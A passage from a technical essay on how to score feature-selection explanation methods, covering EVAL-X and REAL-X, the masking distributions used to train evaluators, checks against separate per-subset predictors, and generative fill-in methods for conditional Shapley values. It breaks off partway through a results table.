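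Nothing suggests that FRESH's extracts are that empty in practice. On film reviews, its classifier reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.94 from 30% of the text, against 0.95 from all of it. People with no training in any code read only FRESH's continuous extracts and judged the sentiment correctly for 92% of the reviews. But they also reached 84% with random passages of the same length, so film reviews are an easy test. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees which words the classifier used but cannot readily explain why the extractor chose them.

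## One evaluator trained on random masks

ROAR and FRESH train a new model on the masks that an explanation method produces, so the model can learn from information in the masks themselves. Jethani and colleagues proposed training on random masks, which carry no such information. Their evaluator, EVAL-X, is a single network that takes any masked input and returns a probability for each class, so one training run is enough to score every explanation method on a dataset.

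Let r be the mask, m(x, r) the input with the features outside the mask hidden, and q the network. Training maximizes

E[ log q(y | m(x, r)) ],

where the average runs over inputs, outcomes and masks, and each feature stays visible with probability one half whatever the input is. The program repeats four steps:

1. Take a small batch of inputs with known outcomes.
2. For each input, toss a fair coin for every feature and hide the features that come up tails.
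3. Compute the log-probability that the network gives to each correct outcome.
4. Adjust the network to raise the average, then start again with a new batch and new masks.

EVAL-X is trained without the explanation method. After training, the program masks each test input according to the method's explanation, and EVAL-X's accuracy on the masked inputs is the method's score.

### Why the best possible network gives F(y | x_S)

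Jethani and colleagues prove that the objective is highest when the network's output equals F(y | x_S) for every subset S. With D features there are 2^D masks, all equally likely, so the objective is an average over subsets:

Σ (1/2^D) × E[ log q(y | x_S) ].

This rewriting requires the mask to be independent of the data. Coin tosses choose the masks without any information about x or y, so the examples that receive a given mask are a random sample of the population. In the three-bit problem, among training examples that show only a, with a = 1, 70% have y = 1. If the switching explanation had chosen the masks, 90% would have y = 1, and the evaluator would learn the explanation conditional from the same training loop.

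The proof also requires a model flexible enough to act as a different function for each mask, so that its predictions for one subset can change without affecting its predictions for the others. The sum is then largest when every term is largest. Each term is the log score of a predictor for one fixed subset, and F(y | x_S) maximizes that score.

To behave this way, the network must distinguish hidden features from visible ones, so Jethani and colleagues define the placeholder as a value that no feature can take. Suppose the program hid bits by setting them to 0. The input 1, 0, 0 could then mean that only a is visible or that all three bits are. The correct probabilities of y = 1 in these two cases are 0.7 and 0.1, but the network would have to output the same probability for both, and the best single value is 0.54. Black pixels would cause the same confusion in pictures of digits, where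 most of the background is black. Giving the network the mask as a second input also solves the problem, and it is safe here because random masks contain no code to learn.

Drawing the masks with a random number generator guarantees that they are independent of the data, but nothing guarantees that the evaluator is flexible enough. One set of weights has to handle every subset of pixels, and a 28 by 28 picture has about 10^236 of them.

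### Training a selector against the evaluator

The same paper introduces REAL-X, an explanation method built on such an evaluator. Like INVASE, it has a selector and a predictor and applies a penalty λ for each feature shown. But its predictor learns only from random masks, which show or hide each feature by a coin toss. For each input in a batch, REAL-X draws one random mask to update the predictor and one mask from the selector to update the selector. Because the predictor never trains on the selector's masks, the two networks cannot jointly learn to encode the prediction in the choice of features. Jethani and colleagues got similar results when they fully trained the predictor before starting on the selector.

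If the predictor were exact, the switching explanation of the three-bit problem would score −0.441 − λ, and the explanation that also shows c would score −0.325 − 2λ. REAL-X would therefore include c when the penalty λ is below 0.116 nats and drop it when λ is higher. L2X and INVASE score better by dropping c at any positive λ.

On the three synthetic datasets with eleven features, REAL-X selected the control-flow feature for every input. BASE-X, which uses the same penalty and optimization technique but trains its predictor jointly, selected it for only 24.5% to 35.0% of inputs. Better optimization therefore can't explain REAL-X's success. Ellinson and colleagues repeated the test 20 times on each dataset, and REAL-X again found the feature every time, while INVASE found it about half the time.

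REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features. On the first dataset, they made up 10.7% of its selections, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that the predictor work with random selections.

### Results on handwritten digits

Jethani and colleagues then scored four methods on MNIST, both with each method's own predictor and with EVAL-X.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
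|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The methods score almost the same under their own predictors, and L2X, which scores highest there, comes last under EVAL-X. REAL-X and BASE-X differ by one point in the first column and by almost 30 in the second, so how the predictor was trained matters a great deal.

The second column, however, compares explanations of different lengths. Under the rule of staying within 5% of the whole-image model, L2X selected a single pixel, while REAL-X selected pixels along the whole digit. Any predictor that relies on the values of the selected pixels would do better with REAL-X's selection than with one pixel. The drop from the first column to the second is more informative than the ranking, because it compares two predictors on the same explanations.

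REAL-X's accuracy also drops, from 93.8% with its own predictor to 86.7% with EVAL-X, although both networks train on the same kind of masks to estimate F(y | x_S). If both estimates were exact, they would agree, so at least one must be substantially wrong on the masks REAL-X selects. A likely cause is that the selector trained against one particular predictor and came to favour masks on which that predictor happened to be accurate. On the eleven-feature datasets, where a network can train on every possible mask, the two accuracies differ by at most 1.5 points.

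### Results on chest X-rays

For a more realistic test, Jethani and colleagues used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They took all 2,776 images labeled cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and added images labeled "normal" to make a set of 5,600. They used 5,000 for training, 300 for tuning and 300 for testing. The methods selected square blocks of pixels instead of single pixels.

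| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| INVASE | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| BASE-X | 74.3% | 51.7% |
| REAL-X | 75.0% | 70.3% |

About half of the 5,600 images show an enlarged heart, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. With 300 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of just under 3 percentage points. The three joint methods are therefore indistinguishable from guessing and from one another under EVAL-X. REAL-X's 16-point lead over L2X is far too large to be due to chance.

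The scores near 50% could mean that the joint methods encode their predictions, or that EVAL-X fails on unfamiliar, mostly hidden images. L2X could show at most ten blocks, while EVAL-X had trained on images with about half their blocks visible. *Learning Accurate ML Explanations with Real-X and Eval-X*, a plain-language account by the paper's first author, treats the scores as proof of encoding.

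### What two radiologists can show

The two radiologists' ranking of the methods helps decide between these explanations because it does not involve EVAL-X. The radiologists saw the four selections for each X-ray in random order and could declare ties.

| Method | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| REAL-X | 1.08 |
| BASE-X | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 2.85 |
| L2X | 3.57 |

Two readers each ranked the methods on 50 images, giving 100 rankings. REAL-X's average rank of 1.08 means that it came first, alone or tied, in at least 92 of them, so the result is very unlikely to depend on which images Jethani and colleagues sampled. It also supports their view that the joint methods' selections left out much of the evidence.

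Two readers are too few to generalize to other radiologists. Fifty images per reader reduce the noise from the choice of images, but they don't show how much other readers would differ, and the paper reports no measure of agreement between the two. The ranking also only compares the methods with each other. The radiologists did not diagnose anyone from the selected blocks, so we don't know how often they would have been right, even with REAL-X.

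The methods could also show different amounts of the image, and a larger selection is easier to diagnose from. Doctors know that an enlarged heart shows at the margins of the heart and chest, so a selection that traces those margins will look right to them whether or not a model needs it.

The radiologists' ranking supports EVAL-X only on which method is best. They ranked the other three methods in the reverse order of their EVAL-X accuracy, though those accuracies are too close for their order to mean much.

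Human judges are also unavailable for some of the problems where explanations would be most useful. Jethani became interested in the subject through a model that uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate how well the heart pumps blood. According to *Learning Accurate ML Explanations with Real-X and Eval-X*, he had heard that physicians could not make that estimate from the recording alone. They would have had no basis for ranking explanations of the estimate, so an evaluator would have had to score them.

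### Masks that never occur in training

If each of 784 pixels stays visible with probability one half, a mask shows 392 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of √(784 × ½ × ½) = 14. Jethani and colleagues trained the MNIST explanation methods for 500 passes through 60,000 images. An evaluator trained for as long would receive 30 million random masks, and the sparsest would show roughly 315 pixels. A mask has about a 1 in 10^233 chance of showing exactly one pixel, and a mask of 50 pixels is also too unlikely to appear in training. EVAL-X's training therefore included no masks resembling L2X's explanations.

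The optimality proof hides this problem. Let p(S) be the probability that training draws the mask for S. The objective then falls short of its maximum by

Σ p(S) × E[ KL( F(y | x_S) ‖ q(y | x_S) ) ].

No term is negative, so the shortfall is zero only if every term is zero. If every mask has some chance of occurring, which is called full support, the evaluator must match F(y | x_S) for every subset to reach zero. A fair coin, a biased coin and any other scheme with full support therefore have the same optimum.

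In practice, training stops before the shortfall reaches zero, so the weight of each mask matters. Errors on common masks add a lot to the shortfall, but an error on a mask with a weight of 10^−236 adds too little for a computer to register. A network could therefore give absurd answers for every one-pixel picture and still have an almost perfect training score.

Something like this may have happened with L2X. Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, 1,135 show the digit 1, so an evaluator that always answered "one" would be right for 11.35% of them, which matches the reported figure after rounding. The match could be a coincidence. But the exact F(y | x_S) might have given L2X a higher accuracy, because a selector that has the whole image can pick a pixel whose brightness favours the right digit. L2X would still be encoding its predictions whatever the exact figure, since one pixel's brightness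 cannot explain the 96.0% accuracy of its own predictor.

Evaluator errors always lower the score for a fixed subset, but they can raise it when the mask varies with the input, because a selector can then choose masks on which the errors increase its score.

Ellinson and colleagues suspect that coin-toss masks are the reason REAL-X predicts less accurately as it selects fewer features. They observed the decline on the synthetic datasets with eleven features, where this explanation is weak. A coin-toss mask shows two or fewer of eleven features 3.3% of the time, so their training run of 500 passes through 10,000 examples would include more than 160,000 such masks. REAL-X also selected too few features when the penalty for selecting each feature was high, which would reduce accuracy even with a perfect predictor.

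Their experiment with 100 features is closer to the MNIST case, because a coin-toss mask then has less than a 1 in 10^26 chance of showing only two features. On a dataset where only two features matter, REAL-X found both when there were eleven features, with a false discovery rate of 9%. With 100 features, its F1 score, which combines missed and false selections, was 48 out of 100.

Either sparse masks or tuning could explain that result. INVASE, which uses no random masks, scored 0 on the same data with the penalty on selected features that ordinary tuning would pick, and 100 with the best penalty. Retraining REAL-X with a different mask distribution would have separated the two causes, but Ellinson and colleagues did not do this.

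### Drawing the number of features first

A simple alternative is to first draw the number of visible features, with every number from 0 to D equally likely, and then choose that many features at random. Of 30 million MNIST masks drawn this way, about 38,000 would show a single pixel, or roughly 49 for each pixel, and about 38,000 would show exactly 50 pixels. There are more than 10^79 ways to choose 50 pixels, so the network would still have to generalize to masks it hadn't seen, but it would have trained on others of the same size.

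Another version draws a visibility rate u evenly between 0 and 1 and then keeps each feature with probability u. It produces the same distribution, because the probability of any particular mask with k visible features is

∫ u^k (1 − u)^(D−k) du = 1 / ( (D + 1) × C(D, k) ),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and C(D, k) is the number of subsets of size k.

In *Masking schemes for universal marginalisers* (2020), Gautam, Lomeli and colleagues compared masking schemes against exact answers. They used an artificial medical model with 24 yes-or-no variables (risk factors, diseases and symptoms), small enough to compute the true probability of a disease given any subset of the other variables. They trained networks to estimate these probabilities from masked data, as EVAL-X does for a class label.

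When training used thousands of times more samples than the model has states, the schemes with full support differed little. After much shorter training, errors were larger and the choice of scheme mattered more, as expected from the weighted sum, because the weights only matter while some error remains. Drawing the size first gave the best results.

One of their masking schemes lacked full support because it showed only variables closely connected to a single randomly chosen disease. Networks trained this way did well on masks of the same kind, but they did worse on masks drawn from all the variables as more variables became visible, even after long training. Some of those masks had never occurred in training, so the proof does not cover them.

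Drawing the mask's size first doesn't always help. In a second test, on an eight-feature dataset of yeast proteins, Gautam and colleagues found no considerable advantage over coin tosses. With so few features, coin tosses produce small masks often enough.

The difference should grow with the number of features, and results from other fields are consistent with this. *UniMASK* (2022), which trains a network to fill in missing parts of sequences of states and actions, notes that a fixed masking rate makes nearly empty and nearly full masks exponentially rare. Choosing the number of hidden items uniformly at random worked much better there. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) tests masking on a neural network that imitates a climate model. Hiding each variable with a fixed probability did about as well as not masking at all, and the paper's "uniform" masking did better. That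 comparison used a coarse version of the model and only one way of preparing the data.

In recent work on feature selection, *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) draws a new masking rate for each training example instead of masking each feature with probability 1/2. It also hides every candidate feature in an extra 5% of cases and shows them all in an extra 15%, so that the network is trained enough on both extremes. It doubles the maximum length of training, presumably because predicting from every subset is harder than predicting from the full input.

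None of these experiments scores the same explanations with two evaluators trained on different masks. They give good reason to expect that training EVAL-X on different masks would change its figures for sparse explanations, but they don't show by how much or in which direction.

Spreading the masks evenly over all sizes is also wasteful if the explanations being scored all show between 10 and 50 pixels. *Selective Concept Models* (2023), which lets users choose the concepts a model may use, points out that the expected error is lowest when the training masks follow the same distribution as the masks used in practice. An evaluator that followed this advice literally would train on the explanation method's own masks, as ROAR does, and learn any code they contain.

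One could compromise by shuffling the explanation method's masks and applying each to a randomly chosen training image instead of the image it came from. The evaluator would then train on exactly the masks it has to score, and because each shuffled mask is independent of its new image, the optimum for those masks would still be F(y | x_S). However, this would require a new evaluator for every explanation method, whereas EVAL-X needs only one.

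## Checking the evaluator against 2,048 separate predictors

The most direct way to estimate F(y | x_S) is to train a separate model for each subset. The model for x1 and x2 takes only those two values as input, so it needs no mask or placeholder. It trains on every example in the dataset, whatever features an explanation method would have selected for that example, so it cannot learn a code. Each model also has its own weights, whereas EVAL-X uses the same weights for every subset. To score an explanation, the program looks up the model for the selected subset and gives it the selected values.

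Jethani and colleagues used three synthetic datasets with eleven features each. For each dataset, they trained a separate model on each of the 2,048 feature subsets and compared the resulting scores with EVAL-X's.

### Earlier uses in dividing credit

Separate predictors come from work on a different problem, dividing the credit for a prediction among the features. One answer is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It gives each player the average gain from adding that player to a group of the others, taken over all possible groups. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, applied it to linear regression, where correlated predictors can make the coefficients misleading. The calculation uses a measure of how well each subset of the predictors fits the data, which requires one regression per subset.

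In *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values*, Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja (2009) explained individual predictions by retraining the classifier on each subset of features and then classifying the same instance again.

In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) use the expression "1 OR 1" to show why they consider every subset of features. The result is certain to be true even if we hide either 1, so hiding one value at a time makes both look irrelevant. If we hide both, the chance of a true result falls to 3/4. The two values together raise it by 1/4, and the Shapley value gives each of them 1/8. The same paper replaced retraining with a sampling method because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature.

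Retraining remains a standard option. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), a survey of 26 explanation methods, lists it among the main ways to remove features, and the software package *shapr* (2025) offers it for estimating a model's expected output given part of the input.

### Three datasets with a known rule

In the datasets that Jethani and colleagues used, the eleven features are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The outcome is 1 with probability 1/(1 + f(x)), where f is one of three functions:

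- A: exp(x1·x2)
- B: exp(x3² + x4² + x5² + x6² − 4)
- C: exp(−10 sin(0.2·x7) + |x8| + x9 + exp(−x10) − 2.4)

The sign of x11 determines which function applies. Dataset S1 uses A when x11 is negative and B otherwise, S2 uses A and C, and S3 uses B and C. Each dataset has 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples.

Ellinson and colleagues suggest why the joint methods selected x11 for between 24% and 62% of inputs instead of always omitting it. A selector can show x11 when it is negative and hide it when it is positive, and the predictor can then treat the placeholder as a sign that x11 is positive. This loses no accuracy and omits x11 for half the inputs. Their own runs fit this explanation, with INVASE selecting x11 about half the time and L2X about 58% of the time. x11 was also almost the only relevant feature INVASE missed, since adding it by hand where it was missing raised the share of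 relevant features found from between 83% and 90% to at least 99.8%.

### The two evaluators compared

Jethani and colleagues report the comparison as AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen example with y = 1 above a randomly chosen one with y = 0. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table also shows the AUROC of each method's own predictor on the same selections.

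| Dataset | Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X | Separate predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | REAL-X | 0.782 | 0.774 | 0.798 |
| S1 | L2X | 0.752 | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| S1 | INVASE | 0.803 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| S1 | BASE-X | 0.799 | 0.762 | 0.773 |
| S2 | REAL-X | 0.805 | 0.804 | 0.807 |
| S2 | L2X | 0.790 | 0.771 | 0.776 |
| S2 | INVASE | 0.806 | 0.783 | 0.788 |
| S2 | BASE-X | 0.805 | 0.773 | 0.777 |
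| S3 | REAL-X | 0.875 | 0.873 | 0.876 |
| S3 | L2X | 0.852 | 0.848 | 0.849 |
| S3 | INVASE | 0.886 | 0.868 | 0.870 |
| S3 | BASE-X | 0.886 | 0.867 | 0.870 |

EVAL-X scores lower than the separate predictors in all twelve rows. On S2 and S3 the gap is at most 0.005, but on S1 it ranges from 0.011 to 0.027, which is as large as some of the differences between methods. REAL-X leads BASE-X by 0.012 under EVAL-X and by 0.025 under the separate predictors.

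Jethani and colleagues say that the differences are small and that the trend among the methods is preserved. REAL-X comes first on every dataset under both evaluators. On S1, however, L2X's AUROC is 0.002 higher than INVASE's under EVAL-X but 0.008 lower under the separate predictors. With 10,000 test examples, an AUROC of about 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.005, so EVAL-X's order for these two methods is weak evidence that L2X is better.

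The separate predictors also help explain why scores fall when EVAL-X replaces a method's own predictor. INVASE's score on S1 falls by 0.063, from 0.803 to 0.740. With the separate predictors the score is 0.767, so 0.027 of the fall comes from EVAL-X's weaker predictions. The other 0.036 is better evidence of encoding, because it remains even with models trained specifically for INVASE's subsets.

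On S1, L2X's score falls by 0.010, but the separate predictors score higher than L2X's own predictor, so the fall is not evidence of encoding. L2X still omits x11 for three quarters of the inputs. Its predictor may have been too poorly trained to benefit from the information in the masks.

REAL-X's own predictor, which also trains on random masks, scores 0.016 below the separate predictors on S1. Two networks trained this way therefore score below the separate predictors on the same selections, which suggests that it is hard in general to fit one model to every subset.

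Rare masks are an unlikely cause here. If EVAL-X trained for as long as the explanation methods, with 1,000 passes through 10,000 examples, its training included each of the 2,048 masks nearly 5,000 times. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about MNIST, where training includes almost none of the possible masks.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the predictions. If an evaluator moved every probability halfway towards 0.5, its probabilities would be wrong and its log score would change, but its AUROC would stay the same. Since the proposed standard is a distribution, comparing log scores would have been a stricter test.

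### Computing the exact answer

The separate predictors that Jethani and colleagues treat as ground truth are themselves estimates, each from 10,000 examples. On synthetic data we can compute F(y | x_S) from the rule that generated the outcomes.

Suppose an explanation of an S1 input shows only x1 and x2. The hidden x11 is equally likely to be negative or positive. If it is negative, function A applies and the two visible values determine the probability. If it is positive, function B applies, and we need its average over the four hidden features x3 to x6, which numerical integration puts at about 0.557. So

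F(y=1 | x1, x2) = ½ × 1/(1 + exp(x1·x2)) + ½ × 0.557.

For x1 = 1 and x2 = −2, function A gives 0.88 and the whole expression gives 0.72. A joint method that shows this pair only when x11 is negative can train its predictor to output 0.88. Under the fixed-subset conditional, the probability cannot exceed about 0.78 for any values of x1 and x2 unless the explanation also shows x11.

The subset containing only x1 shows how a separate predictor can be wrong. For any value of x1, positive and negative values of x2 are equally likely and their effects cancel, so function A averages exactly 0.5. The true probability that y = 1 is therefore about 0.53 whatever x1 is. A model trained on x1 alone should output that constant, but in a finite sample y = 1 will be slightly more common at some values of x1 than at others, and a flexible model will partly fit those chance differences. Even the overall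 frequency of y = 1 has a standard error of 0.005 in 10,000 examples.

The same kind of calculation works for all 2,048 subsets, because the features are independent and the hidden ones can be averaged out. It would measure the errors of both EVAL-X and the separate predictors, whereas the published comparison measures only the difference between them. The separate predictors are probably closer to the truth, since they don't have to share weights. Their higher AUROC doesn't prove this, because some errors raise the score when an explanation method chooses the subset.

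### The number of models

Eleven features need 2^11 = 2,048 models, which would take 34 hours at one minute per model. Twenty features need 2^20, or about a million, which would take two years at the same rate. The 784 pixels of an MNIST image would need about 10^236 models.

Scoring a given set of explanations takes far fewer models, because only the subsets that occur in them need one. The 10,000 MNIST test images can produce at most 10,000 subsets per explanation method. L2X's single-pixel explanations can produce at most 784, and each model would have one input. Training these single-pixel models would show whether EVAL-X's accuracy of 11.4% for L2X is about right, but Jethani and colleagues ran their check only on the synthetic data.

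### What a sample of subsets can recover

A random sample of subsets is enough for some purposes. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) estimates how much each feature contributes to prediction across a population. It starts from the best predictive performance, such as AUROC, any model could achieve with a given subset. A feature's importance is its Shapley value, the average improvement from adding it to subsets of the other features.

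Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw subsets at random, with probabilities based on the weights in the Shapley value.
2. Train a model on each distinct subset drawn.
3. Measure each model's performance on data held out from its training.
4. Fit a weighted regression of performance on which features each subset contains. The coefficients estimate the features' importance.

Part of the error comes from having a limited number of examples, and part comes from drawing a limited number of subsets. Drawing more subsets cannot reduce the first part, so the second only needs to be about as small. Williamson and Feng prove that this takes a number of draws proportional to the number of examples, however many subsets exist. They applied the method to 4,000 intensive-care records with 37 features, which have about 137 billion subsets. They needed models for only 119 of these subsets, and each analysis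 took two hours.

The procedure produces 37 importance values with confidence intervals. It does not provide F(y | x_S) for subsets it never drew, so there is still no model to score an explanation that selects one of them.

A population average is also easier to estimate than a single patient's probability. Performance is highest when the model is exactly right, so small errors barely reduce it. Under Williamson and Feng's conditions, this loss is at most proportional to the square of the model's error. With 10,000 examples, a typical model error of 0.1 would lower the average by something like 0.01, which is about the size of the unavoidable sampling error. The estimated probability for a single patient would still typically be off by 0.1.

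Individual predictions are also based on much less data. Only about five of the 10,000 training examples in S1 would have x1 within 0.1 of 1 and x2 within 0.1 of −2, so the model must rely on more distant examples. Williamson and Feng write that valid inference about importance for a single observation "appears difficult, if not impossible".

An explanation method's score is an average over many inputs, but the evaluator's errors don't fully average out, because the method chooses a subset for each input. In the three-bit problem, suppose an evaluator gives probability 0.73 instead of 0.70 to y being equal to the visible bit. This error lowers the log score of an explanation that always shows a by 0.002. It raises the score of the switching explanation by 0.027, because the bit that explanation shows matches y 90% of the time. An evaluator can therefore be accurate on fixed subsets and still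 give misleading scores to the explanations it is used to evaluate.

### Newer comparisons

Recent comparisons of separate predictors with single models are mostly about estimating a trained model's expected output given part of its input, rather than observed outcomes, but the estimation problem is nearly the same. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) tested both approaches, and separate models fairly consistently performed best.

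*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) extended that study with TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN takes in a training set and new cases and predicts in a single pass, so it can serve as a separate predictor for each subset without retraining. In simulations with eight features, where the exact answer was computable, TabPFN was generally more accurate as a separate predictor for each subset than as a single model for all subsets. The best single-model version used a different set of masked examples for each subset size, which gave TabPFN more examples of the kind of mask it had to handle.

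Olsen and Christensen also used a wine dataset with eleven features, which have 2,048 subsets, as in the check on EVAL-X. They explained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They scored each estimator by its mean squared difference from the forest's output on the full input. This measure is lowest for the exact conditional expectation.

| Estimator on the wine data | Error (lower is better) | Time |
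|---|---|---|
| Separate random forests | 0.071 | 9 h 21 min |
| One random forest for all subsets | 0.085 | 1 h 55 min |
| Separate TabPFN predictions, best version | 0.129 | 29 min |
| Separate linear regressions | 0.146 | 5 s |

Separate forests beat a single forest, in line with the results for EVAL-X. But the single forest beat both TabPFN and the linear regressions, although those made separate predictions for each subset. On a dataset of abalone measurements, however, TabPFN had the lowest error of all the methods and took about four minutes, compared with almost twelve hours for the previous best. Olsen and Christensen attribute the difference to the model being explained, since TabPFN imitates smooth functions better than the abrupt steps of a forest. The accuracy of separate predictors therefore depends heavily on the type of model, and 2,048 poorly suited predictors can be a worse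 reference than the single evaluator they are supposed to check.

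## Filling in the hidden features with a generative model

F(y | x_S) is an average over the values that the hidden features might have. One can therefore estimate it without training a predictor on partial inputs at all, by inventing plausible values for the hidden features and averaging an ordinary model's predictions. For a given input and subset S, the program goes through four steps:

1. Draw values for the hidden features from an estimate of their distribution given x_S.
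2. Combine them with the visible values into a complete input.
3. Run a predictor trained on whole inputs on the result.
4. Repeat K times and average the predicted probabilities.

In symbols,

F(y | x_S) ≈ (1/K) × Σ q(y | x_S, x_H(k)),

where q is the predictor, x_H(k) is the k-th set of drawn values, and the sum runs over the K draws. The predictor needs no placeholder and never receives a mask. One generative model can serve every subset, so scoring explanations for 10,000 images with K = 250 takes 2.5 million predictions but no further training.

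### Three sources of error

The estimate can be wrong because K is finite, because the generative model draws from the wrong distribution, or because the predictor is wrong about complete inputs. The total error is the sum of these three parts:

- sampling error: the average of q over the K draws, minus its average over infinitely many draws from the same generative model
- generative error: the average of q under the estimated distribution of the hidden features, minus its average under the true one
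- predictor error: the average of q under the true distribution, minus the average of F(y | x) under that distribution

Sampling error is the easiest error to control. In the three-bit problem with only a = 1 visible, the probability of y = 1 is 0.9 for three in four completions and 0.1 for the rest. The average over K draws has a standard error of 0.11 for K = 10 and 0.022 for K = 250. This noise lowers the log score on average, because an underestimate decreases the logarithm more than an equally large overestimate increases it. The reduction here is about 0.03 nats for K = 10 and 0.001 for K = 250.

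Generative error is harder to deal with, and it can make the predictor's errors worse. Suppose again that b always copies a, so that the true probability of y = 1 given a = 1 is 0.9. A generative model that treats the bits as independent pairs a = 1 with b = 0 half the time, which never happens in the data. A predictor that follows the true rule for y then averages 0.7, one that looks only at a averages 0.9, and one that looks only at b averages 0.5. All three are equally accurate on real inputs, so no test on real data could show which average to expect.

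With a good generative model, the predictor receives only realistic inputs. Averaging over different completions partly cancels its errors, but any general tendency to overestimate one class's probability remains in the average.

Most of the research on fill-in concerns Shapley values for a trained model. There, the predictor in the formula is the model being explained, so predictor error is zero by definition. Anyone who uses the same technique to predict real outcomes has to account for predictor error as well as the errors described in these studies.

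### Drawing the hidden values

Kernel SHAP, a widely used way to approximate Shapley values, fills in the hidden features with values from random training examples, regardless of the values of the visible features. This is correct only if the visible and hidden features are independent. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) replaces only this step of Kernel SHAP, with several alternatives.

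Their Gaussian method assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, and estimates its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ from the training data. The hidden features given x_S are then also normal, with

mean μ_H + Σ_HS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S) and covariance Σ_HH − Σ_HS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SH,

where the subscripts pick out the parts of μ and Σ that belong to the hidden and visible features. For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9, seeing x1 = 2 gives x2 a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44. If the outcome is 1 exactly when x2 exceeds 1, its probability is 0.97. Drawing x2 independently of x1 would give 0.16.

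The Gaussian copula method does not require individual features to be normally distributed, so it can handle skewed ones. It converts each feature's values to a normal scale by rank, draws the hidden values there with the Gaussian formula, and converts them back. *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas* (2021) points out that the method is still quite restrictive about how features can depend on each other. For example, if x2 were the square of a standard normal x1, the two would have no correlation on the normal scale, and the method would treat them as independent.

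The empirical method assumes no particular distribution and borrows hidden values from similar training examples:

1. Measure the distance D between the visible values and those of each training example, adjusting for the features' spread and correlations.
2. Give each example the weight exp(−D² / 2σ²).
3. Keep the examples with the largest weights until they account for, say, 90% of the total.
4. Combine the hidden values of each with x_S, run the model, and take the weighted average.

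The bandwidth σ determines how similar an example must be. A small σ gives noisy estimates because they rely on a few close matches, while a large σ includes examples that don't match well. As σ approaches infinity, the method reverts to Kernel SHAP. Close matches become scarce as the number of visible features increases, so Aas and colleagues tried a combination that uses the empirical method when at most three features are visible and the Gaussian or copula method otherwise.

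They tested the methods on simulated data, for which they could compute the true Shapley values. In the hardest test, ten skewed, heavy-tailed features imitated bank transaction data, and a boosted-tree model predicted an outcome that changed in steps. The table shows the mean absolute error of the Shapley values over 1,000 test inputs.

| How the method draws the hidden values | Error |
|---|---|
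| Independently (Kernel SHAP) | 1.182 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical, σ = 0.1 | 0.307 |
| Empirical up to three visible features, then copula | 0.236 |
| Empirical up to three visible features, then Gaussian | 0.199 |

The copula did worse than the plain Gaussian method on skewed features, even though it was designed for them. The combined methods may have a small unfair advantage, because Aas and colleagues chose the limit of three features by an ad hoc procedure. Still, all the alternatives were far better than independent draws. In simpler tests with three normal features, Kernel SHAP did worse than the alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. When the features formed two separate clusters, the empirical methods did best.

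The choice of method can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' accounts. For one customer, the combined method attributed the largest increase in risk to a group of related features, while Kernel SHAP attributed the largest decrease to the same group. Nobody knows the true attributions for a real customer, so the simulations are the main reason to trust the combined method.

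### One network for every subset

In 2022, Olsen and colleagues adapted a neural network called VAEAC (a variational autoencoder with arbitrary conditioning) to this task. A variational autoencoder learns a compressed random representation of the data from which it can generate new examples. During training, VAEAC hides some features of each example and learns to generate them from the rest. A single network can then draw hidden values for any subset, including categorical features, which the Gaussian and copula methods can't handle directly. Like EVAL-X, it has the weakness that one set of weights must handle every mask.

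*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* tested VAEAC against the older fill-in methods and against regression models that predict the expected output directly from the visible features. The simulations used eight normally distributed features. The correlation between neighbouring features was 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and decreased with distance along the list. Each experiment used 1,000 training examples and measured the mean absolute error of the Shapley values on 250 test inputs. The models being explained ranged from linear regressions to random forests.

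When the features were uncorrelated, independent draws did well, as did a method that fits a decision tree for each subset and takes hidden values from training examples in the same leaf. When the features were correlated at all, the Gaussian and related parametric methods were usually the most accurate. The main exception was a purely linear model, for which separate linear regressions were best. VAEAC and the tree method generally came next at correlations of 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.9, they were generally less accurate than separate projection pursuit regressions, which add up smooth curves fitted to weighted sums of the features.

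The Gaussian method had an advantage in the simulations because the features were normally distributed. It did less well when the simulations were repeated with features from the Burr distribution, which is skewed and heavy-tailed. A method that assumed the Burr distribution did best there, and VAEAC was generally second. Few people know the distribution of their data that well, so VAEAC's result is probably more relevant in practice.

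On real data the true Shapley values are unknown, so the study used the same measure as Olsen and Christensen, the mean squared difference from the model's output. This equals the estimate's squared error plus a term that is the same for every method, so it can rank the methods but can't show how close any of them is to the exact answer.

| Method | Abalone (7 features) | Diabetes (10 features) | Wine (11 features) |
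|---|---|---|---|
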